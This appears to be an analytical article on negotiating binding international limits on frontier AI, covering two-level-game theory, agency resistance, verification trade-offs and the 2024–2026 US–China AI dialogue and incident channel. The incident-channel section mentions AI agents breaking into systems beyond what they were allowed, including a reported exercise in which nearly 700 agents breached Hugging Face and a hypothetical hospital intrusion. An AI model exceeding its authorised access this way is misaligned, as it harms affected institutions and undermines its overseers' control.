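# Negotiating International Agreements on Frontier AI Against Institutional Resistance

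## Binding agreements on frontier AI and who can block them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. What counts as frontier changes with the technology, so laws and proposals often define it by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An international agreement on frontier AI would commit states to limit its development or let others supervise it. By late 2026 no agreement in force set a binding limit, although the United States and China had opened a dialogue on the subject. A government that wants such a limit has to negotiate with other governments and with those at home who can block it: its own agencies and armed services, its legislators, and the companies that build the systems.

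Frontier AI is also a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, liken AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and note that private companies and research organisations do most of the development. A limit on frontier AI would affect ordinary commerce, so many more people would have a reason to object than to a limit on missiles, which mainly concerns a few armed services and their contractors.

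### Treaties, executive agreements and political commitments

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement that binds states to obligations towards one another. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go to the Senate, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. An executive agreement is equally binding on the United States internationally, but the president concludes it on his own authority or with simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon obtained such majorities in 1972 for the Interim Agreement, which froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Under a 1961 statute, the president cannot agree to militarily significant limits on US armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Whether a limit on training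 AI models would count as a limit on armaments is unsettled.

A political commitment is a public promise by governments or companies that creates no legal obligation. One fairly successful example is the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members restrain their exports of certain classes of missiles. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from cases like it that legal status has had little effect on whether arms control works. Armies used poison gas in the First World War, for example, despite treaty bans. They attribute compliance to reciprocity, the fear that others will answer a violation in kind. They draw on James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

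This challenges the view that signing an agreement is enough. But Lamberth and Scharre also grant that a formal text helps states agree on what they are restraining, and that institutions in democracies can make compliance "sticky" even after the other side has cheated. A further difficulty with frontier AI is that an agreement would largely have to limit what companies do. A president's promise to a foreign leader does not by itself bind a company, so a government usually needs domestic law, and therefore the votes to pass it.

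### How a state becomes bound

Ratification is the domestic approval by which a state becomes bound by a treaty. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents by a two-thirds vote of the senators present. If all hundred attend, thirty-four can block it. In his memoirs, Jimmy Carter called this rule "an unhappy and unique feature of our democracy." He added that many treaties never reach the Senate because presidents can tell in advance that they lack the votes.

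In China, the constitution gives the decision to ratify treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. Under the 1990 treaty-procedure law, the State Council, China's cabinet, reviews the signed text and submits it to the committee, and the president ratifies it once the committee has decided. Lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval. The committee is unlikely to reject an important agreement, because the Communist Party's leadership settles such questions beforehand. Ministries and the armed forces have to raise their objections at that earlier stage, mostly out of public view. Foreign negotiators can make a reasonable guess at how the US Senate will vote, but they have much less information for predicting China's decision.

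### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) is the standard account of how international bargaining and domestic approval interact. At what Putnam calls Level I, negotiators for two states work out a tentative agreement. At Level II, each side's constituents decide whether to accept it. They cannot amend the text without reopening the talks, so they must choose between this agreement and none. A state's win-set is the set of all agreements its constituents would approve, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

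Putnam uses "ratification" loosely, for any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect. The ratifiers may be agencies, trade unions, industries or even armed forces. He mentions the Japanese military's special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

Suppose two states are negotiating a limit on frontier AI, with strictness running from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a complete halt). State A can win approval at home for anything from 3 to 7, which is its win-set, and state B's win-set is 6 to 9. Any deal from 6 to 7 would pass in both. Now an intelligence agency in A persuades enough legislators that a limit above 5 would leave the country exposed. A's win-set shrinks to 3–5, and B still cannot go below 6, so no deal is possible even though both leaders still want one. A's leader then offers the agency a side payment, which is something given to a domestic opponent in return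 for accepting an agreement, such as a larger budget for watching foreign AI programmes. The agency drops its objection to limits up to 6, so A's win-set widens to 3–6 and a deal becomes possible, but only at 6.

By the same arithmetic, some domestic opposition may help a negotiator. If the agency had cut A's range only to 3–6, A's negotiator could have said truthfully that 6 was the most he could get through at home, and B would have had to accept its own loosest terms. American diplomats used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least sixty-seven senators. The tactic is risky. Putnam found that negotiators usually understand each other's domestic politics badly, and a side that keeps narrowing its range can eliminate the overlap without noticing. A partner may also doubt that a leader can deliver what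 he signs. Putnam calls such a failure to deliver involuntary defection, which he distinguishes from deliberate cheating.

Side payments work best when they go to people whose support is in doubt. The Carter White House offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama treaty through. Offering them to committed supporters would have gained no votes. A national leader can also block an agreement. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the Senate and the public in 1919 would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could also accept, but Woodrow Wilson refused the reservations.

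Domestic division can sometimes help governments reach an agreement. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that other countries were demanding, and the foreign pressure helped it win. Putnam thinks this is most likely when an agreement affects different groups unevenly. Arms talks tend to set hawks against doves, and in those talks division mostly narrows the range of possible agreements. Frontier AI probably lies between the two cases, since a limit would hurt the leading developers more than the firms behind them, and some officials already want restraint for their own reasons.

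### Why agencies resist, and how

Applying Putnam's scheme requires a theory of what the ratifiers want. For government agencies, the usual starting point is *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968), which presents two alternatives to the common model of a government as a single rational actor. In the organisational model, agencies' routines limit what leaders can choose and affect what happens to their orders. In the bureaucratic politics model, policy results from bargaining among individual leaders with differing power and interests.

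An episode from the missile crisis illustrates his point. On 4 October 1962 officials approved a spy-plane flight over western Cuba, where they suspected there were Soviet missiles. The plane did not photograph the missiles until 14 October. In the ten days between, the State Department pressed for less risky methods while the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots would fly. Those involved were defending what they saw as their own responsibilities, and none of them wanted the missiles to stay hidden.

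Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the models' internal logic and concluded that all of them needed substantial reformulation. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thought that even the revised 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis left some of the conceptual problems unresolved. It seems safer to use Allison's models as a guide to what to look for than to predict who will win.

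An agency may oppose an agreement because of its mission or its budget. A service whose task is to stay ahead in some technology will tend to see a limit on that technology as a threat to its task. Putnam notes that in the Law of the Sea negotiations, the US Defense Department cared most about sea-lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. If each agency sets the national position on "its" issue, he argues, the resulting package is almost sure to be unacceptable abroad. Allison attributed the Soviet missile defence system to an air-defence organisation whose priorities and funds kept the programme going. He expected that Soviet leaders would have to interfere with that organisation before any talks on such systems could succeed.

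Secrecy is harder to judge because it both protects real capabilities and hides poor performance. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes both. In the 1980s, the Soviet leadership concluded that its military opposed inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence. The British Admiralty had a better case in 1932, when it warned that inspectors might discover how depleted some stocks of war material were, a weakness Britain could tolerate only while other countries did not know of it.

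Some resistance rests on sincere judgments about security that may turn out to be right. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States grows so attached to the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that no meaningful agreement is possible between the United States, which wants stability, and rivals that want to overturn the status quo. Even someone who rejects that conclusion can accept that an official who believes it has a duty to say so.

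Agencies seldom need to oppose an agreement openly, because they control much of the technical advice that leaders rely on. When John F. Kennedy asked in 1962 whether a limited air strike could destroy the missiles in Cuba, the responsible general would guarantee no more than 90 percent effectiveness. Allison says the estimate was false, but it helped rule out the strike. An agency can also insist on a demand that it expects the other side to refuse, and such demands are hard to tell from honest ones. In the first round of the INF talks, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere", but its own policymakers later decided they could not accept such inspections on American soil.

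Leaks can also block an agreement. Putnam recalls that the American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured exchanging arms for hostages in the 1980s, and that the talks collapsed once they became public. After an agreement is signed, an agency can be slow to carry out the terms it dislikes. It can also bypass the leader and appeal to legislators. This is especially effective in Washington, where a third of the Senate plus one can block a treaty.

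Companies have comparable reasons to resist: revenue, trade secrets, competitive position, and sometimes an honest belief that a rule is badly made. They may have more control over technical advice than any agency does, since they hold much of the expertise in frontier AI. They can lobby, fund campaigns, threaten to move work abroad or comply slowly. Putnam observes that when the burdens of an agreement fall on a few, those few exert special influence on ratification. But a company may welcome a limit that also holds back its rivals. US trade negotiators learned to involve industries early. A 1974 law set up private-sector committees alongside the talks, so that interest groups saw for themselves what would have to be given up to meet their demands.

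### When states want a limit and can keep one

Even a leader with no opposition at home might not want an agreement. Lamberth and Scharre argue that an agreement's success depends on its desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness. They count a weapon as horrible if it causes needless suffering, cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, or threatens to destabilise the political or military order. Feasibility depends on how clear the rule is, whether states can comply with it and verify one another's compliance, and how many states have to take part.

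States have largely given up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far more horrible, because nuclear weapons are so much more useful to them. Even states that intend to show restraint can fail by accident. Germany and Britain both refrained at first from bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain then ended its own restraint by bombing Berlin in reply.

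AI looks unpromising on most of these counts. Its military value may be high, its definition is vague, and Lamberth and Scharre doubt that any scheme to stop it from spreading would work. But they are writing about military uses of AI in general. Frontier AI is a narrower target because only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models, so an agreement would need fewer parties. Lamberth and Scharre also observe that states sometimes find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it, which gives advocates of a limit a reason to act soon.

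### Verification and the transparency–security trade-off

Verification is how parties find out whether the others comply. A state can do its own remote monitoring with tools such as satellites and seismometers, which are known as national technical means. It can also ask for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility.

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states so rarely agree to limit arms. Arms races are expensive, and in principle two rivals could agree on the outcome a race would produce and save the money. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, which Coe and Vaynman find insufficient because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. If inspectors could go anywhere, they would detect cheating at once and trust would hardly matter. Coe and Vaynman therefore try to explain why states refuse such extensive inspections.

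Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces new arms within a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from the deal, which the cheater could lose. G is what the new arms would be worth to the cheater, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

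If λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the temptation is 7 and the penalty is 2 + 8τ, so a deal needs a detection rate τ of at least 0.625. If satellites and spies have only a 0.4 chance of detecting cheating, the state would have to admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum detection rate the transparency requirement. A "closed deal" meets it without the monitored state's cooperation, while an "open deal" meets it with inspections or other access.

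The transparency–security trade-off arises because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack it. Past some level of access, the inspecting state learns so much that it would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. This limit is called the security requirement. If it is a detection rate of 0.7 in the example, any rate between 0.625 and 0.7 will support a deal. If it is 0.5, no level of inspection satisfies both sides, and they arm. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.

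The severity of the trade-off depends on what the parties want to limit and what other secrets are near it. Plants that make fissile material for nuclear weapons are few, large and slow, so monitoring them requires relatively little access. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, small-scale work that is easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing, and inspectors would need access to many military bases to monitor it. Dual-use technology further increases the access needed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but they reached no agreement on aircraft because factories that built civil planes could soon switch to bombers.

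Their starkest case is Iraq after 1991. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that had concealed those programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

The main objection to the theory, a view held by earlier scholars of verification, is that domestic politics does more than military secrecy to stop arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is an obstacle only because of the trade-off, which leads each side to refuse the inspections that would satisfy the other side's hawks. Their account of the INF Treaty does not fully fit that reply. They say that Soviet leaders came to accept inspections largely because they stopped believing their military's assessment of the risk,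 and that redesigned procedures also lowered the risk itself. If so, the severity of the trade-off is partly a matter of estimation, and the agencies that supply the estimates may have the most to hide.

Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* gives domestic politics a larger role than her earlier coauthored work did. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in a rival country can make an agreement more likely, because a state that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and takes a chance on a deal if it includes intrusive monitoring.

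The National Institute for Public Policy's complaint points to a different weakness in the model, which assumes that a state that detects cheating will end the deal and punish the cheater. If governments ignore the cheating they detect, better monitoring won't deter it. Trachtenberg's argument is a weaker objection, because the model already assumes that the two states want opposite things, and it still allows deals that both would keep.

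All this concerns whether an agreement can hold once rivals are bargaining. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) treats why adversaries negotiate at all as a prior question, and the questions to ask about any such negotiation start there. Who took the initiative, and what did they hope to gain? Who resisted, how, and how good were their reasons? What side payments did the resisters receive? How would the parties verify each other's compliance? If they reached an agreement, what came of it?

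## The US–China talks on advanced AI, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in California the previous November. Officials from the State Department and the National Security Council led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology. The two governments issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

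The one specific result of that period came from the leaders themselves, when Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so the change was mainly in China's position. The statement was a political commitment, and neither side offered a way to verify it. Neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, so nobody in either country had much reason to resist.

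### Beijing and Washington

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting was mostly about trade. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump's China visit highlights Iran deal* lists rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft, farm exports, a new Board of Trade and a new Board of Investment, but nothing on AI.

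AI entered the agenda through the trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's September visit and concentrated on creating a channel for warnings about AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua also placed the AI discussions within "consultations on economic and trade issues" (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). The US Treasury had thus taken over a subject that security officials and diplomats had handled in 2024. Bessent worked openly, unlike Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin, who used a secret line to prepare the missile agreements of 1972.

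The White House published the results of the Washington summit late on 25 September. According to the fact sheet quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange to take place by November. Super intelligence is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. They had also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel the next day and promised to speed up separate work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

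The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the Americans' wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The term itself matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason for some caution about American claims of what Xi has agreed to when no Chinese text supports them.

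Trump's remarks gave little sign of a plan to go further. Al Bayan reports that he told reporters he and Xi had talked at length about superintelligence, then said they had not spent much time on it. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Bessent said in a New York speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning against illusions about the two countries' differences. It is unclear whether officials exchanged any testing methods in November, or whether the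 Dialogue met separately from the leaders.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the Chinese readout. In it, Xi calls for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump names super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to draft an action plan for their overall relationship. The readout contains no limit on AI and does not mention military decisions.

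The American side had not published its own readout when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* went to press after the meeting. The main American account came from Bessent, speaking on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same sentence he said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

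These are two different rules. The first covers every military decision, so a drone that chose its own target would break it. The second covers only major actions, and a single drone strike might not count as one. Later in the interview, Bessent gave only the narrower version, that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in the Lima statement, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds is involved in the decision. Similarly, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US government broadcaster VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

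VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. The Lima statement was narrower, but each government had published it and could hold the other to its words. In Shenzhen there was only one minister's summary, worded loosely enough to permit most of what either military is known to be planning. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, notes that on 30 September Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, on human responsibility and human skills in AI-assisted warfare, had not passed.

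Some press reports went further. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claimed on the day of the meeting that the leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails. The Chinese readout does not support this. The nearest American evidence is Trump's remark at a press conference on 20 November, reported by Frudd, that he and Xi had agreed to implement some "joint guardrails". Trump did not say what they were, and he may have meant the understanding that Bessent had described that day. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain their trade truce, which expires in January, but a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne said the decision on the truce was still to be made at the next summit. The safest conclusion is that Trump claimed guardrails of some kind, but no document shows the two governments agreed on any.

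That next summit is the G20 meeting in Miami on 14–15 December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said the United States had cut down the G20 agenda and saw the event mainly as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he told reporters only that China would be represented in some way, according to myportal.gr's *Τραμπ* (2026). The known topics for Miami are tariffs and the truce. Britain, which has its own plan for AI, takes over the G20 presidency for 2027.

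### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is the most concrete agreement between the two governments. It could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, though it would not restrict what anyone builds. For example, if an AI agent from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, Chinese officials might take this for an American military operation unless someone in Washington quickly convinced them it was a mistake.

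For this to work, the company would have to notice what its agent had done and tell its government. Officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and, if so, get the warning to someone on the other side who could act on it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even this modest measure depends partly on the companies, and on governments' willingness to regulate them.

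No alert threshold is public. In September, Berkowitz found it unclear which kinds of incident would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The analysts VOA interviewed differed on which incidents would trigger an alert. Triolo suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought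 that anything touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach the two leaders. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts than Chan's and require each government to admit many more failures by its own companies.

As EconoTimes describes Bessent's idea, each side should promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. These admissions may be the hardest part, because a useful warning would have to explain what the model did and perhaps how it got past its safeguards. That information would help the other side judge or copy the model's capabilities, which is a mild form of the transparency–security trade-off. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

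The governments also have not announced any way to check that the other side reports what it should. A government that kept quiet about an incident would risk discovery only if the victim traced the attack. Compliance with the military understanding would be even harder to check, because a weapon that waits for an officer's approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't, and an inspector who could examine its software would probably learn how to defeat it.

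### The chip rule and the divided administration

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department filed a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The same department wrote the rule and led the talks, so the episode does not seem to fit the familiar pattern of an agency at home undermining a leader who seeks an understanding abroad.

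American export controls already restricted shipments of the most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent their computing power from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power used by American regulators. Nvidia's H100 chip rates just under 16,000 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than leading developers use to train a frontier model. The control continues after the chips are sold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A foreign data centre that later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold needs authorisation, and exporters have to keep records of how it checks its customers.

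The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes many purchases by companies headquartered in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies rarely credit their own regulations to another department. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took the phrase as a sign of a split within the government over whether to issue the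 rule at all.

Two days before the announcement, Bessent had made that split public. He said on CNBC that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on an export control list. Commerce "has the pen", he said, and he was frustrated. In *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, an Associated Press report, Catalini and Rugaber (2026) write that Megaspeed had been accused of sending advanced Nvidia chips to China illicitly, which it denied. They also cite a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Commerce did not immediately respond to their questions.

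The Treasury wanted both tighter chip controls and a dialogue with China. Bessent saw no contradiction because he treated competition and shared danger as separate subjects. On 20 November he said that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI, but that a human role in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That separation may work for an incident channel, but it would not work for a limit on frontier AI, which would restrict the lead he wants to keep. His account of the danger was also one-sided. He claimed that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, but in the best-known incident of the year, as VOA recounts, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the American platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

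The State Department seems to have sided with the Treasury on chips. Bessent said that State wanted Megaspeed listed, and a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times says that it helped draft the November rule. State's view of the AI dialogue is not public. Bessent is also the only source for the Defense Department's position on Megaspeed, and it is not known whether that department objected to the understanding on military AI.

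Commerce is the hardest to judge, because most of the account comes from its opponents. Lutnick may have wanted to protect Nvidia's sales to China, but there are less damaging explanations. The bureau is supposed to both promote trade and protect technology, and by the summer of 2025 it could barely do either. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) describes lost staff, overdue rules and a backlog of licence applications that one official called the longest in more than three decades. The delays also held up sales that Lutnick had publicly approved, which is hard to explain as favouritism towards exporters.

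The November rule also had a legal problem. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill that would let it regulate such rentals. According to WilmerHale, the bureau appears to claim much of this authority in the rule without the new law. A Commerce official could have doubted the rule's legality without wanting to help Nvidia or China.

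Trump's position moved during the same weeks. Bessent said on 13 November that the president wanted China to receive no Nvidia chips above the H100. A week later he named the H200, a more powerful chip, as the best China could buy under licence. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about the divisions in his administration, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which compiles other outlets' reports, adds that he had put off tougher chip limits and suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. Some of the delay Bessent blamed on Commerce may therefore have started with the president. After the summit Bessent played down the quarrel and said that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions".

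### What is known of the Chinese side

Reporters have described the American quarrel in detail, but no comparable account is available for China. The foreign ministry led China's delegation in 2024, and AI came up in economic and trade consultations in September 2026. It is not clear which Chinese body is responsible for the new Dialogue or would answer the incident channel. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the foreign and commerce ministries both objected publicly after the chip rule. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures. It is also unclear from these responses whether the ministries would support a limit on China's own developers.

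Even less is known about the armed forces' position. Liao told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. If he is right, its commanders have a reason to dislike any rule that requires a person to review an AI recommendation before an order is given. No evidence shows whether they raised this with Xi. The absence of Chinese leaks does not mean that there was no resistance, since ministries and the military normally object before a position becomes public.

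Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that officials in Beijing see the latest chip controls as a result of divisions within the US administration, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit likewise thinks they regard Trump as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, Head Topics reports. If so, Beijing may value the AI dialogue partly as a way to keep Trump engaged while it tries to slow the export controls. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University offered a more official view, telling Global Times that the presidents have reached a consensus and working teams should now carry it out.

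### Do the agencies or the leaders stand in the way?

Wu holds the officials responsible for what happens next, and part of the record fits this account. The AI dialogue came out of meetings between the leaders, and the chip rule strained relations just before the third meeting. According to The Straits Times, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. On this reading, the two leaders moved towards an agreement, and their governments have been making it harder to reach.

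No agency is known to have opposed the Dialogue or the incident channel. The administration's internal dispute was about chips, and the winning side included Bessent, who had done the most to create the channel. The NSC, which shared responsibility for the rule, works directly for the president. The rule could still damage the talks if China retaliates, or if Chinese officials conclude that the Americans will keep tightening controls whatever Trump says to Xi. So far it has not blocked any AI limit the leaders had agreed to, because no such limit was under negotiation.

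The other reading is that the leaders do not want limits, and the evidence for this is strong in Trump's case. At the APEC summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, VOA reports. In Ireland in September, he had said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and he said almost the same at the White House the day after meeting Xi. When he agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

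Trump has made some statements that point the other way. After Shenzhen he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd reports that he would accept reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If Trump means what he says, his win-set includes some safety measures but nothing costly to the leading American companies. An incident channel would easily fit within it, but a binding limit on frontier development almost certainly would not.

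Xi's position is harder to read than Trump's. He has spoken more consistently about keeping AI under human control, and a limit might suit China because it is behind. But in its readout from Shenzhen, China asked for communication and coordination, which would not slow any Chinese laboratory. Chris McGuire, a former NSC official, argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a freeze while it is second. McGuire told a panel that the September results might already be near the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University similarly told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly for competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult.

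The second reading therefore explains more. If officials had blocked a limit that Trump wanted, evidence of this would probably have appeared by now, since Bessent complained openly about Commerce over chips. No proposal for such a limit by either leader has become public. The first reading still helps explain the chip dispute, in which Trump seems to have been more lenient than several of his departments.

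Congress could change the American position. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and the new Congress sits from January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling strongly that they would press for stricter chip controls, which Beijing would resent. At least one Democrat also wants much stricter limits on AI itself than Trump does. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of the House of Representatives, wrote in November that Congress should "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban artificial superintelligence.

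## From the Bletchley Declaration to the proposed Manchester Compact

Other governments have tried to agree on frontier AI, mostly at a series of summits that Britain began in 2023. Every text from those summits is a political commitment. The Council of Europe has produced a binding treaty on AI, but it exempts most of what a limit on frontier AI would have to cover. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, now wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027.

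### Four summits and two UN bodies

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. They warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study its risks together, but left each government to choose its own policies.

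Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its job was to test frontier models before and after release for dangers as extreme as humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute has outlasted the summit's promises and is now Britain's main asset in these negotiations, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

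In Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that could help someone acquire chemical weapons. China attended but did not sign. Ten countries and the EU signed a separate leaders' declaration in favour of safe, innovative and inclusive AI.

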